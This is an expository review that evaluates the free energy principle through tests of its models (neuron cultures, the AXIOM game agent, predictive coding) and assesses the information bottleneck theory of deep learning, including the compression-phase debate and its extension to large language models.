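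Leventov finds the published step from the free energy principle to active inference unconvincing, a concession that matters more than any of these exchanges. The principle, in its newer form about paths, concerns beliefs about the present, while active inference needs beliefs about the future. Leventov suggests treating active inference as inspired by the principle rather than derived from it. If so, the success of an active inference program is evidence for that program's design but little evidence for the theorem.

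The harshest recent attack, the preprint *The Emperor's New Pseudo-Theory* (2025), ignores these distinctions. It argues that the principle is "fundamentally unscientific", relabels ordinary feedback control as active inference, and has never yielded a novel, testable prediction about brain or behaviour, and it calls for the principle to be retired immediately. Part of this criticism fails because being unfalsifiable is no reason to reject a theorem. A claim that free energy theorists count every outcome in their favour applies only to those who present the theorem as an empirical discovery, though some do, or at least write as though they do. The charge about predictions is more serious, and settling it requires examining the record of specific models.

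Maxwell Ramstead, who co-wrote two of the defences above, has recently been more guarded about the principle. In the abstract for a lecture on 17 September 2026, on the University of Twente's *Philosophy Colloquium Lecture* (2026) page, Ramstead promises to cover both the principle's usefulness and the ways it "has yet to live up to the hype". The abstract lists what people have taken the principle to be, including an empirical principle, a mathematical theory of every "thing", a metaphysics of mind and a theory of consciousness, and Ramstead writes that it is difficult to see how all of this can be true at once.

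## Tests of models built on the free energy principle

Models built on the free energy principle include a learning rule for neurons in a dish, a program that plays arcade games and a method for training artificial networks. Each could have failed, so their results are evidence of some kind. It is less clear whether the models succeeded because of the principle or would have succeeded as easily without it.

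### Neurons in a dish

In *Experimental validation of the free-energy principle with in vitro neural networks*, Isomura, Kotani and colleagues (2023) grew cortical cells from rat embryos on a dish with 64 electrodes in its floor. Half of the electrodes delivered electrical pulses in patterns that depended on two hidden sources, which switched on and off at random. Of these 32 electrodes, 16 followed source 1 with a probability of 75% and source 2 with a probability of 25%, and the other 16 did the reverse. Separating the two sources resembles picking out two voices at a noisy party. The cells received a new pattern every second for 256 seconds, then rested for about four minutes. The team repeated this cycle 100 times with the same sequence of patterns, over about 14 hours.

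Some of the cells came to fire strongly when source 1 was on and weakly when it was off, while others did the same for source 2. A drug that blocks NMDA receptors, which many synapses need to change strength, reduced the effect. The team's 2015 study, *Cultured Cortical Neurons Can Perform Blind Source Separation According to the Free-Energy Principle*, had already found this separation of sources. The 2023 paper added a prediction of how the learning would unfold.

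To make the forecast, the team modelled each culture as two groups of neurons that add up weighted inputs and fire accordingly. The activity of this simple network moves downhill on a cost function, and the team showed that the function has the same form as the variational free energy of a statistical model with two hidden on/off causes. Firing then corresponds to the belief that a source is on, and synaptic strengths to beliefs about how the sources drive the electrodes. The firing threshold corresponds to the prior probability that a source is on. The same function gives a learning rule for the excitatory synapses:

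$$\Delta W \;\propto\; \langle x\,o\rangle-\langle x\rangle\,\hat W$$

Here $x$ is the neuron's firing, $o$ is 1 if the electrode delivers a pulse and 0 if not, $\hat W$ is the synaptic strength rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, and angle brackets denote averages over time. The first term is Hebbian, meaning it strengthens inputs that are active when the neuron fires. The second is homeostatic and stops the strengths from growing without limit. Learning stops when $\hat W$ equals the share of the neuron's firing that coincides with a pulse. For a neuron that fires exactly when source 1 is on, that share is 0.875 for an electrode that mostly follows source 1 and 0.625 for one that mostly follows source 2.

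The team estimated the thresholds and starting strengths from the first ten sessions and ran the rule forward for the remaining 90. The error in the forecast strengths stayed below 4%, and the team reports predicting more than 80% of the neuronal responses in session 100. Simulations also suggested how drugs would affect learning, which failed in the model if the prior was 0.2 or 0.8 instead of the correct 0.5. Diazepam (which makes neurons less excitable) and bicuculline (which makes them more excitable) both impaired learning in the cultures. A 2025 review, *Dissociated neuronal cultures as model systems for self-organized prediction*, calls the experiment "the most direct evidence yet" that cultures perform this kind of inference.

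The 4% figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because nobody measured the synapses. Isomura and colleagues calculated the "observed" strengths from the recorded firing, using the formula for the point at which the rule stops changing them. They applied the same formula to the forecast firing to get the forecast strengths, so the match in strengths largely repeats the match in firing. The observed strengths also moved downhill in free energy, but this is unsurprising because they are defined as the ones that minimise the cost function for the recorded firing.

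The forecast of the firing itself is a better test, but it also has weaknesses. The team sorted electrodes into source 1 and source 2 groups by their average responses over all 100 sessions, so later data influenced which electrodes the forecast covered. The pulses were the same in every session, so a forecast that repeated the responses from session 10 might have done fairly well. The main text doesn't report such a comparison.

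The main text also doesn't fit a rival learning rule to the recordings. Isomura and colleagues cite earlier theoretical work to argue that simple Hebbian rules with an arbitrary form can't separate the sources. But the more serious rival is a Hebbian rule with the same homeostatic term, which a physiologist might propose without knowing about free energy. That rule would make identical predictions because it is the same equation. The 2015 study had already attributed the learning to a modified form of Hebbian plasticity.

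The principle might still have contributed, because Isomura and colleagues say it is needed to determine the best balance between the Hebbian and homeostatic terms. Anyone could test this by fitting rules with several balances to the first ten sessions and checking which one best forecasts the rest. So far, the experiment supports a particular learning rule and provides some support for the principle as a way of finding it.

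### A game-playing agent

VERSES is a company whose chief scientist is Karl Friston. Its game-playing agent, AXIOM, learns from pixels without a neural network or gradient descent. Heins, Van de Maele and colleagues (2025), in *AXIOM*, built it from four mixture models, which describe data as coming from a number of simple clusters. In a game like Breakout, where a paddle bounces a ball at a wall of bricks, they work as follows:

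1. The slot model groups pixels into objects by colour and position, such as the ball, the paddle and the bricks.
2. The identity model sorts objects into types by colour and shape, so that what the agent learns about one brick applies to the others.
3. The transition model keeps a library of simple motions, such as falling or moving left, and all objects share it.
4. The recurrent model learns which circumstances lead to which motion and reward. For example, a ball that reaches the paddle bounces, and a ball that reaches the bottom of the screen costs a point.

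AXIOM adds a cluster when no existing one explains a new observation well. Every 500 frames it tries merging clusters in the recurrent model, and keeps a merger if the simpler model predicts rewards and motions at least as well. Merging can let it generalize from a few separate misses to the rule that missing the ball anywhere is bad. Its belief updates lower variational free energy.

The agent plans by expected free energy, which the previous section wrote as risk plus ambiguity. The same quantity can be rearranged as

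$$G=-\,\mathbb{E}[\log p(x)]-I(x;z)$$

The first term is low when a plan leads to preferred observations. The second, the mutual information between observations and hidden states, favors plans that reduce uncertainty. AXIOM uses a variant with the game's reward in the first term and the expected information gain about its own recurrent model in the second. It simulates 512 possible sequences of 32 actions, scores each by its expected reward plus a small bonus for information gain, and takes the first action of the highest-scoring sequence.

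VERSES mainly compared AXIOM with DreamerV3, a Google DeepMind agent that learns a model of its world with a neural network of 420 million parameters. AXIOM has between 0.3 and 1.6 million parameters. Both played Gameworld 10k, a set of ten simple arcade games with a limit of 10,000 steps. According to VERSES's *Mastering Gameworld 10k in Minutes with the AXIOM 'Digital Brain'*, AXIOM averaged 0.77 and DreamerV3 0.48 on a scale where 0 is random play, 0.5 is competent and 1 is optimal. AXIOM took 3,175 steps to become competent, while DreamerV3 took 24,207 when allowed to train past the limit.

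VERSES also writes that AXIOM beat its rivals in all ten games, but the results in the scientific paper contradict this. The paper compares AXIOM with two efficient neural-network agents, DreamerV3 and BBF. AXIOM's mean reward was higher than both agents' in six games, level with the better agent's in two, and lower than both in Cross (crossing a busy road) and Drive (avoiding other cars).

VERSES built Gameworld 10k itself, and the games suit AXIOM's assumptions because their objects are single-coloured, move along continuous paths and only occasionally affect one another. The fit was deliberate, since VERSES describes the benchmark as a test of whether such assumptions let an agent learn from as little data as people need. The comparison therefore mainly shows that an agent given correct assumptions learns faster than one that must discover them.

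VERSES also published the outside validation, *Verses' AXIOM* (Deshpande, Chauhan and Agrawal, 2025). The first two work for Soothsayer Analytics, a data science firm, and Agrawal is listed as a research assistant at VERSES. They reran AXIOM and DreamerV3 and got rewards similar to those in the original paper. Their results on speed are less favourable to AXIOM than the company's. With a single threshold for all games, which they say follows VERSES's definition, AXIOM needed 2,063 steps on average. The ten DreamerV3 figures in the same table average about 2,067, counting only runs that reached the threshold. DreamerV3 often failed to reach the stricter thresholds set for each game, succeeding in only three of ten runs in Gold (collecting coins while avoiding dogs) and four of ten in Hunt, a similar game. AXIOM's advantage in those games looks real, but the claim of sevenfold faster learning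 depends heavily on the threshold.

Heins and colleagues also removed parts of AXIOM to see which ones mattered. Adding up each version's mean rewards over the ten games gives a rough comparison, though the games with the largest scores dominate the total.

| Agent | Total of mean rewards |
|---|---|
| AXIOM, complete | 712 |
| AXIOM without information gain | 849 |
| AXIOM without merging | 371 |
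| AXIOM with the interaction distance set by hand | 935 |
| DreamerV3 | 21 |
| BBF | 15 |

Removing the information-gain term raised the mean reward in eight of the ten games, although many of the differences were small compared with the variation between runs. Heins and colleagues explain that hitting a car or a rock is informative at first, so an agent that seeks information does it repeatedly and loses points. The largest improvement was in Cross, though there the agent without the term gave up trying to cross the road after a few collisions. The team expects information gain to help in games that are harder to explore, and that may be right. But in these games the term, which is the part of the planner most characteristic of active inference, did not improve the score overall. An agent without it that plans for reward using a learned model is doing ordinary model-based reinforcement learning.

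Merging helped a great deal, especially in Gold and Hunt, where the player moves freely around the screen. Hand-setting the distance at which objects interact also helped. These results support Bayesian mixture models and built-in knowledge about objects, neither of which requires the free energy principle.

### The Atari challenge

VERSES had announced a different test before Gameworld 10k. In early 2024 the company set out to match the best agents on Atari 100k, a benchmark that allows 100,000 steps per game, using only 10,000 steps. It released preliminary results with a press release on 22 January 2025 (VERSES, 2025). The accompanying report, *Mastering Atari Games with Natural Intelligence*, covers Pong, Boxing and Freeway. In the sample games the company chose to show, its agent won at Pong by 20 points to 6 and at Boxing by 83 to 63, and crossed the road 17 times in Freeway.

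VERSES trained only one rival, IRIS, on the same 10,000 steps, and chose it because it was the quickest to set up. It compared its agent with the two strongest rivals, BBF and EfficientZero, only through their published scores from 100,000 steps. VERSES promised more games, outside validation and a full paper. Four months later, the AXIOM paper used Gameworld 10k instead and left Atari to future work. The company says Atari games contain oddities, such as delayed penalties, flashing objects and unrealistic bounces, that reward tricks over understanding. This is a fair criticism of Atari as a test of physical intuition, but an agent that relies on assumptions about objects also needs testing where those assumptions fail, and Atari games would have tested that.

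### Predictive coding as a way to train networks

Backpropagation is the standard way to calculate how each parameter in a neural network affects the loss. It runs the network forwards to get an output, then passes the error backwards through every layer. Many neuroscientists doubt that brains do this. In a predictive coding network, each layer predicts the activity of the next, and each connection changes according to signals available at that connection. Under common simplifying assumptions (Gaussian noise and a single best guess for each activity), the network's variational free energy becomes a weighted sum of squared prediction errors.

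Take the smallest possible case, with an input $x$, one hidden activity $z$ and a target output $y$:

$$F=\tfrac12\,(z-w_1x)^2+\tfrac{\alpha}{2}\,(y-w_2z)^2$$

The network first adjusts $z$ to lower $F$, holding the weights $w_1$ and $w_2$ fixed, and then adjusts the weights. Let $x$ and both weights equal 1, so the network outputs 1, and let the target be 2. Backpropagation on the usual squared error would increase both weights by the same amount. With $\alpha=1$, predictive coding moves $z$ to 1.5 and changes the weights in proportion to 0.5 and 0.75, so the two methods disagree. With $\alpha=0.01$, $z$ hardly moves from 1. After dividing by $\alpha$, the weight changes are 0.99 and 1.00, almost exactly what backpropagation gives.

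In larger networks too, predictive coding approximates backpropagation when the hidden activities stay close to their forward-pass values. When they move further, it is a different learning method, which may be better or worse. A chapter of the doctoral thesis *Towards Scaling Deep Neural Networks with Predictive Coding* (2025) treats predictive coding as trust-region optimisation, a family of methods that limit each step to a region where a local approximation of the loss is reliable.

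Innocenti, Achour and Buckley (2025) write in *μPC* that predictive coding and similar algorithms have "notoriously struggled" to train very deep networks. They trained networks of up to 128 layers on simple classification tasks, with little tuning and performance competitive with current benchmarks. They did this by changing how the signals scale with the network's width and depth, using Depth-μP, which theorists had developed for ordinary deep networks. They say that this fixes only some of the instabilities they found. Training is also slow because the activities must settle before each change to the weights, a problem that *Faster Predictive Coding Networks via Better Initialization* (2026) tries to address.

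This is progress for predictive coding but provides little support for the free energy principle. The technique that made the deep networks trainable came from elsewhere, and success on simple classification tasks doesn't show that brains learn this way. If predictive coding closely matches backpropagation, its performance also can't show which of the two better describes the brain. That would require recordings of neurons in cases where the two methods predict different changes.

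### What would have counted against the principle?

If AXIOM had lost every game, or predictive coding had never worked beyond ten layers, researchers could have blamed the mixture models or the Gaussian assumptions and kept the free energy principle. The success of these models is therefore at most weak evidence for the principle.

The neuron experiment comes closer to a test, but Isomura and colleagues interpret it in a way that lets both good and bad learning fit the principle, although only some patterns of learning fit the specific model. They cite a theorem that any system that minimises a cost function under uncertainty can be seen as performing Bayesian inference, and they describe the drugged cultures, which learned poorly, as performing inference with a bad prior. They acknowledge that the principle can arguably describe any biological data, so showing that a description exists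 is not enough.

Models built on the free energy principle include one claim that could be shown to be false, which is that neural activity and synaptic change both reduce the same free energy function. An experimenter could infer this function from a neuron culture's activity alone, use it to predict how particular synapses should change, and then measure those synapses directly. If they reliably changed in the opposite direction, the claim would be false for that culture. This would count against the principle as an account of neurons only if its supporters had agreed beforehand not to save it by choosing a different generative model. Even then, the result would not affect Friston's theorem about systems with a steady state.

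## The information bottleneck: the claim of a compression phase and its tests

The free energy principle makes few predictions until someone chooses a model. The information bottleneck theory of deep learning was easier to test because its proponents described what should happen inside an ordinary network during ordinary training. They claimed that each layer first gains information about the labels, then spends most of training discarding information about the input. Other researchers could check this on a small network, and within a year some reported that it was not true in general.

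### The objective and the information plane

Naftali Tishby, Fernando Pereira and William Bialek proposed the information bottleneck in 1999 as a method of compression that deliberately loses detail. Let $X$ be an input, $Y$ the label to predict and $T$ a compressed version of the input. A good $T$ keeps little information about $X$ overall but most of what $X$ reveals about $Y$, so the method picks the $T$ that minimises

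$$I(X;T)-\beta\,I(T;Y)$$

Here $I$ is mutual information, and $\beta$ sets how many bits about the input it is worth keeping for each bit about the label. Take the earlier example of a playing card, with its suit as $X$ and its colour as $Y$. $T$ could copy the suit, record only the colour or stay blank:

| $T$ | $I(X;T)$ | $I(T;Y)$ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| the suit | 2 bits | 1 bit | $2-\beta$ |
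| the colour | 1 bit | 1 bit | $1-\beta$ |
| blank | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Copying the suit never has the lowest score, because it stores an extra bit that doesn't help to predict the colour. Recording the colour has the lowest score if $\beta$ is above 1, and staying blank has the lowest if $\beta$ is below 1.

In 2015 Tishby and Noga Zaslavsky suggested treating each layer of a neural network as a $T$ and plotting the layers on the information plane, a graph with $I(X;T)$ on the horizontal axis and $I(T;Y)$ on the vertical axis. Each layer is a point that moves up during training when it gains information about the label and left when it discards information about the input. The amount of information a layer has about the input limits how much it can have about the label, and these limits form a curve that no layer can cross. They suggested that well-trained layers should end up close to this curve.

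### The 2017 experiment

In *Opening the black box of Deep Neural Networks via Information*, Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017) tested the idea on a problem with only 4,096 possible inputs, each a pattern of 12 binary digits. The digits stood for 12 points on a sphere, and the label depended only on features of the pattern that don't change when the sphere rotates. The patterns fall into 64 groups, where those in the same group can be rotated into one another, so a layer could keep only the group and still predict the label as well as possible.

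The network's layers narrowed from 12 neurons to 2. Each hidden neuron summed its weighted inputs and applied the tanh function, which maps any number into the range from −1 to 1. To calculate the information in a layer, Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby divided this range into 30 equal bins and recorded which bin each neuron's output fell into for each of the 4,096 patterns.

They trained 50 networks from different random starting weights, using 85% of the patterns. For the first few hundred epochs (an epoch is one pass through the training data), the layers gained information about the label. For most of the remaining 10,000 or so epochs, the layers lost information about the input, and they ended up very close to the theoretical curve.

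Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby attributed the loss of information about the input to noise in stochastic gradient descent. Up to about epoch 350, the average gradient was much larger than the gradient's variation from batch to batch, so the weights moved steadily in one direction. After that, the variation was much larger than the average, and the weights wandered randomly, limited by the need to keep the training error low. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby argued that this wandering reduces each layer's information about the input towards the minimum compatible with a low error.

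When they trained on only 5% of the patterns, the layers also lost information about the label during the compression phase. They attributed this overfitting largely to the compression. They wrote that the finding needed checking on larger problems. On MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, they had measured only the gradients. Still, they believed that compression was largely responsible for the absence of overfitting in deep learning, and that their findings, if they held generally, could explain its "phenomenal success".

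Saxe, Bansal and colleagues (2019), in *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning*, an updated version of a 2018 conference paper, identified three claims in this work:

- Training has a fitting phase followed by a compression phase.
- Compression causes networks to generalise well.
- The randomness of stochastic gradient descent causes the compression.

### What the bins measure

The first problem is with the measurement. A standard trained network is deterministic, so the same input always produces the same activity. If the inputs vary continuously and the neurons use tanh, a layer's activity usually encodes the input to unlimited precision, and the mutual information between input and activity is infinite. The 2017 inputs were discrete, so the mutual information was finite, but it was also constant. Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues explain in *Estimating Information Flow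 in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) that different input patterns almost always produce different activities in such a network. With 4,096 equally likely patterns, the true mutual information is therefore 12 bits in every layer throughout training.

So why did the plotted curve fall? Saxe and colleagues found the answer in a single neuron. Let $x$ come from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and let the neuron put out $\tanh(wx)$, where $w$ is its weight. Sort the output into 30 equal bins between −1 and 1. The input determines the bin, so the information between them is just the entropy of the bins:

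$$I=-\sum_{i=1}^{30}p_i\log_2 p_i,\qquad p_i=\Phi\!\left(\frac{\operatorname{artanh} b_{i+1}}{w}\right)-\Phi\!\left(\frac{\operatorname{artanh} b_i}{w}\right)$$

Here $b_i$ and $b_{i+1}$ are the edges of bin $i$, and $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $z$. The top bin, for example, runs from 14/15 to 1, and the output lands there when $wx$ is above 1.68. With $w=1$ this happens for 4.6% of inputs. With $w=10$ the input only has to exceed 0.168, which happens 43% of the time. Doing the same for every bin gives these totals:

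| Weight $w$ | Inputs in the two end bins | Information, 30 bins | Information, 2 bins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0% | 2.64 bits | 1 bit |
| 1 | 9% | 4.88 bits | 1 bit |
| 10 | 87% | 2.04 bits | 1 bit |
| 100 | 99% | 1.15 bits | 1 bit |

With a small weight, the outputs fall into the few bins around zero. A medium weight spreads them almost evenly across the bins, and the information comes close to its maximum of 4.91 bits. With a large weight, the neuron saturates, meaning that nearly all its outputs are close to −1 or 1, and the bins record little more than the sign of the input. A tanh network usually starts with small weights and saturates as it trains, so the binned information rises and then falls.

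But the neuron has lost no information, because anyone who knows $w$ can recover $x$ exactly from $\tanh(wx)$ in every row of the table. The fall also depends on the choice of bins. With two bins, there are no phases. Once the bins are narrow enough, each doubling of their number adds about one bit to the measured information, without limit.

With a rectified linear unit (ReLU), by contrast, the information keeps rising as the weight grows, if the bins have a fixed width. A ReLU outputs zero for negative sums and leaves positive sums unchanged. Half of the inputs land in the bin that contains zero, and the other half spread over more and more bins as the weight grows. Each doubling of a large weight adds about half a bit.

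### Four tests

If this explanation is right, replacing tanh with ReLU in the full network should remove the compression phase. Saxe and colleagues reproduced the 2017 result with the original code and then made this change, using 100 bins across the whole range of the ReLU outputs. Information about the input rose throughout training in every ReLU layer. They found the same difference between tanh and ReLU in larger networks trained on MNIST, where they estimated the information without bins. ReLU is common in practice, so a theory that applies only to tanh networks can't explain deep learning's general success.

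Saxe and colleagues tested the role of randomness by training on the whole dataset at every step. This removes the variation between batches, so the weights can't diffuse. The tanh networks compressed about as much as before, and the ReLU networks still didn't compress. Gradients also went from steady to noisy in networks that never compressed. They found a gap in the theoretical argument too. Random wandering might maximise the entropy of the weights across many training runs, but compression concerns uncertainty about the input given the activity of one trained network. They saw no general reason why maximising the entropy of the weights should lead to compression.

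To test the link with generalisation, they used linear networks, in which each neuron simply puts out its weighted sum. One linear network, the teacher, generated the data by adding noise to its outputs, and another, the student, learned from them. With this arrangement the student's error on new data has an exact formula:

$$E=\lVert W_{\text{teacher}}-W_{\text{student}}\rVert^2+\sigma^2$$

The first term measures how far the student's overall input–output map is from the teacher's, and $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise in the data. Neither student compressed, though one generalised well and the other, trained on as many examples as it had inputs, overfitted badly. Saxe and colleagues also trained tanh networks on only 30% of the original patterns, and these compressed while overfitting. Together with the earlier runs, these results showed that networks can generalise well or badly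 whether or not they compress.

Ignoring irrelevant input must still be useful sometimes. Saxe and colleagues built a task with 30 inputs that affected the answer and 70 that contributed only noise. The hidden layer's information about the 70 irrelevant inputs rose at first and then fell, as the theory suggests. However, this decline happened while the network was still learning about the relevant inputs, and the layer's total information about the input didn't fall. A network can therefore learn to ignore noise without a separate compression phase, and a plot of total information won't show that it has.

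### The reply on estimation

Lorenzen, Igel and Nielsen (2022), in *Information Bottleneck*, describe the exchange that followed on the conference's public review site. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby claimed to have data that falsified the critique, said that Saxe and colleagues "don't know how to estimate mutual information correctly", and gave an example of a ReLU network with both phases. Saxe and colleagues then tried two other estimation methods and still found no compression in ReLU networks. A later team using a new estimator did see two phases in the disputed ReLU example, and *Visualizing Information Bottleneck through Variational Inference* (2022) reports two phases on MNIST with another method.

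Better estimation could not have settled this, because the more accurate the estimate for a deterministic tanh network, the closer its curve comes to a flat line at 12 bits, or to infinity. The curve falls only if the analyst assumes bins or noise that the network itself doesn't contain. Saxe and colleagues stress that this assumption is separate from the choice of estimator. They calculated the information in their linear networks exactly, but still had to assume a level of noise first.

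The assumption also allows the measured information to change while the network's behaviour stays the same. Doubling the weights leading into a layer of a linear network and halving the weights leading out of it leaves the output unchanged for every input, so the network generalises exactly as before. But the layer's activity is twice as large relative to the assumed noise, so the measured information is higher. Saxe and colleagues describe a family of networks that differ in this way.

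*On Information Plane Analyses of Neural Network Classifiers* (Geiger, 2020) reviews the studies that followed. Of the 20 entries in its table, six report compression, five report none and nine have mixed results. Much of the disagreement comes from the estimators, whose results Geiger considers not directly comparable. Geiger also finds the evidence against a causal link between compression and generalisation more convincing than the evidence for one.

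Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby kept to their account. In slides for a September 2018 tutorial, Tishby (2018) still listed the layers' convergence to the theoretical curve as a main result. Shwartz-Ziv's doctoral thesis, *Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (2022), repeats the claim of two phases and includes a study of infinitely wide networks, for which many information measures have exact formulas. According to the thesis, compression of the input contributed to generalisation in these networks, while Geiger lists the same study as finding no compression and arguing against the causal link. Part of the disagreement may be over the meaning of "compression", because one network can hold less information about the input than another without going through a phase of losing it.

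### Networks that really lose information

Goldfeld and colleagues avoided the problem by adding a small random number to the output of every hidden neuron, both in training and in use, so that the layers lost some information and kept a finite amount. The noise did little harm to accuracy on MNIST, where a network with noise of standard deviation 0.1 made 51 validation errors on average, against 50 for the same network without noise.

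They then rebuilt the 2017 tanh network with even weaker noise, and information about the input did rise and then fall. It fell because inputs with the same label clustered, producing more and more similar activity as training went on, until the noise made them impossible to tell apart. In noise-free networks, the binned information tracks the same clustering, although it doesn't measure mutual information. The 2017 plots therefore showed a real change in the geometry of the layers, which was wrongly described as a loss of information about the input.

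Goldfeld and colleagues also trained the noisy network with a constraint on its weights that kept most neurons from saturating. This removed almost all of the compression, yet test accuracy was 98%, compared with 97% for the network that compressed. In the network without the constraint, the test loss began to rise at about epoch 3,200 while two of the layers were still compressing. Both results are further evidence against a simple causal link between compression and generalization, though they come from one small problem.

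They also found compression in a noisy linear version of the 2017 network, which complicates the explanation based on tanh because linear neurons can't saturate. The network's layers formed clusters as they projected the data into fewer dimensions. Saturation is therefore one of several causes of clustering, and Saxe and colleagues' linear networks show only that networks without saturation don't always compress.

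Lorenzen and colleagues avoided estimating mutual information in another way. They rounded each neuron's output to one of at most 256 values while the network was training and running, so the bins were part of the network and the mutual information could be computed exactly. They trained 50 tanh networks and 50 ReLU networks on the 2017 task for 8,000 epochs. The output layer compressed in both types, but the only hidden layer that compressed was the last one in the tanh networks. They conclude that the original result was not purely an artefact of binning, and that the critics were right about ReLU.

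Their experiments on MNIST suggest that compression is easiest to see in networks with very narrow layers. A ReLU network with a layer of two neurons showed small compression phases but reached only about 90% accuracy. Wider networks exceeded 95%, but nearly all their layers kept the maximum possible information throughout training, so the exact calculation is almost no help in understanding how these more accurate networks learn.

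Information can also be present in a layer but hard to extract. To measure this directly, Schneider and Prabhushankar (2024), in *Understanding and Leveraging the Learning Phases of Neural Networks*, trained a second network, a decoder, to reconstruct the input image from a layer's activity. They repeated this at many points during the training of image classifiers, including two widely used designs with ReLU. The reconstruction error stayed nearly constant at first, then fell, and then rose late in training, mostly in the layers near the output.

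This is probably the best evidence that something like the second phase occurs in realistic networks, although it concerns what a particular decoder can recover rather than mutual information. It gives little support to the idea that the late phase helps generalisation. Schneider and Prabhushankar found that if a network will later be retrained on another task, its first training should stop well before its accuracy peaks, because by the peak it has lost detail that the new task may need.

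### A proved link to generalisation

None of these experiments rules out that a network with less information about its inputs would, other things being equal, generalise better. Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues conjectured in 2019 that, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\text{generalisation gap}\;\le\;\sqrt{\frac{2^{I(X;T)}+\log(2/\delta)}{2n}}$$

The generalisation gap is the expected loss on new data minus the training loss, and $n$ is the number of training examples. Kawaguchi, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *How Does Information Bottleneck Help Deep Learning?*, explain that the argument is wrong for ordinary training because it treats the encoder, the layers that turn $X$ into $T$, as if it were fixed before anyone saw the training data. An encoder that learns from the data can memorise it and still output very little information.

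The conjecture fails badly for the network that memorised random labels on CIFAR-10. Let $T$ be the class the network predicts. There are ten classes, so $I(X;T)$ is at most 3.32 bits and $2^{I(X;T)}$ is at most 10. With 50,000 training photographs and $\delta=0.05$, the conjectured limit on the gap between training and test error is about 1.2 percentage points, but the actual gap was about 90 points.

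Kawaguchi and colleagues proved a bound with an extra term that covers this case. Leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, it is

$$\text{generalisation gap}\;\lesssim\;\sqrt{\frac{I(X;T\,|\,Y)+I(\phi;S)+1}{n}}$$

The term $I(X;T\,|\,Y)$ is the information that the layer keeps about the input beyond what the label gives. In the card example, it is one bit if $T$ copies the suit and zero if $T$ records the colour. In $I(\phi;S)$, $\phi$ is the encoder and $S$ is the training set, so this term measures how much information the encoder holds about its particular training examples. It is large for a network that has memorised random labels and zero for an encoder trained entirely on other data. The bound holds for every layer, so the layer where it is smallest gives the tightest guarantee.

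The theorem also makes the choice of bins less arbitrary, because wider bins don't automatically strengthen the guarantee. They reduce the information term, but the analyst must add a penalty for how much the binning could change the network's loss.

To test whether these quantities track generalisation, Kawaguchi and colleagues trained 540 networks on CIFAR-10 with varied designs and settings. The sum of the two terms, at the layer where it was smallest, had a rank correlation of 0.86 with the generalisation gap, compared with 0.85 for information about the input alone, averaged over layers. The difference was larger in linear correlation, where the sum reached 0.85 and the best measure of input information alone reached 0.72. These correlations are strong, but they don't show that compression caused the better results, and the team had to add noise for the analysis because the networks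 were deterministic. They also compared finished networks, so the results don't show whether compression happens in a late phase of training. Kawaguchi and colleagues describe controlling the bottleneck as "not the only or necessary way" to limit generalisation error.

### The three claims

Compression does not always follow fitting. Whether it does depends on the activation function, the width of the layers, and the precision or noise of the neurons. In some networks, inputs with the same label cluster late in training, and input detail becomes harder to recover. This observation is useful, but it is narrower than the original claim, which was about deep learning as a whole. The tests used small networks and image classifiers, so claims about large language models need separate evidence.

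The experiments contradict any simple version of the claim that compression causes good generalisation, since networks can generalise without compressing and can overfit while they compress. However, the generalisation gap is guaranteed to be small if a layer keeps little superfluous information and its encoder has retained little information about the particular training set. The condition on the encoder is essential, as the random-label network shows.

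**The claim that the noise of stochastic gradient descent causes compression** has fared worst. Tanh networks compress about as much when trained without batch noise, and the noisy stage of training also occurs in networks that don't compress. Batch noise might still add to clustering in some networks, but it isn't needed for the compression that Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby used it to explain.

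## The information bottleneck in large language models

The 2017 claims and the replies to them rested on small networks that sort inputs into classes. A large language model instead predicts the next token, a word or part of a word, from the text before it. *Learning is Forgetting* (Conklin, Hosking and colleagues, 2026) argues that the information bottleneck describes these models well. It reports that pre-training, the long first stage of learning from trillions of tokens, first adds information and then compresses it, and that models end up close to the theoretical limit. A companion post by Conklin, *I am, myself, a lossy compression*, adds the causal claim that compression is "the reason why a model like an LLM can generalize so well".

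### Soft entropy

For every token it reads, each layer of a language model produces a hidden state, a list of thousands of numbers. Sorting each number into bins would take too much memory, so Conklin and colleagues use soft entropy, a method from Conklin's doctoral thesis, *Information Structure in Mappings* (2025). It treats each layer as follows:

1. Rescale every hidden state to length 1, so that only its direction matters.
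2. Draw 100 directions at random and calculate the cosine $c_i$ between the state and each of them. The cosine is 1 for the same direction, 0 for a right angle and −1 for the opposite direction.
3. Convert the cosines into 100 shares that add up to one, using the softmax formula $s_i = e^{c_i/\varepsilon}/\sum_j e^{c_j/\varepsilon}$. When the temperature $\varepsilon$ is low, the nearest direction gets almost everything.
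4. Average the shares over all the tokens in the sample and take the entropy of the result. Divide by $\log 100$, so that the highest possible score is 1.

The average over layers is $H(Z)$. Repeating the calculation with only the states that carry a label $x$, such as the token "bank", gives $H(Z|x)$, and the information is the difference:

$$I(X;Z)=H(Z)-\sum_x P(x)\,H(Z|x)$$

Suppose hidden states have two dimensions, the reference directions are north, east, south and west, and the text contains only "bank" and "tree", equally often. Every "bank" points north and every "tree" points east. Before rescaling by the maximum, the method correctly gives one bit of information about the token at a very low temperature. At a temperature of 1, it gives 0.16 bits, although the tokens are as easy to tell apart as before.

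The temperature therefore plays the same role as bin width did in 2017. Conklin and colleagues set it with a formula that depends on the number of dimensions, which helps when comparing models of different widths, but the result still depends on the assumed blur. The estimate is also coarse. With 100 directions, it can register at most 6.6 bits for a layer, while identifying one of 50,000 equally likely tokens takes 15.6 bits.

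The method does fix one problem that Saxe and colleagues raised. Doubling all of a layer's activations no longer changes the measured information, because the first step removes the length of the activation vector.

### Two phases, in some models

Conklin and colleagues take $X$ to be the text up to and including the current token and $Y$ to be the text that follows. Long stretches of text rarely recur, so they cut both to between one and four tokens, although the model itself reads up to 512. They call $I(X;Z)$ complexity and $I(Y;Z)$ expressivity, and define

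$$\text{optimality}=\frac{I(Y;Z)}{I(X;Z)}$$

They followed OLMo2 7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, through its published training checkpoints, using 10,000 samples of web text. Both kinds of information rose at first. Around the time the loss began to flatten, complexity started to fall and optimality to rise. During this second phase, expressivity held steady with one-token labels but fell with wider ones. The two phases also appeared with 50 reference directions instead of 100, and on two other datasets.

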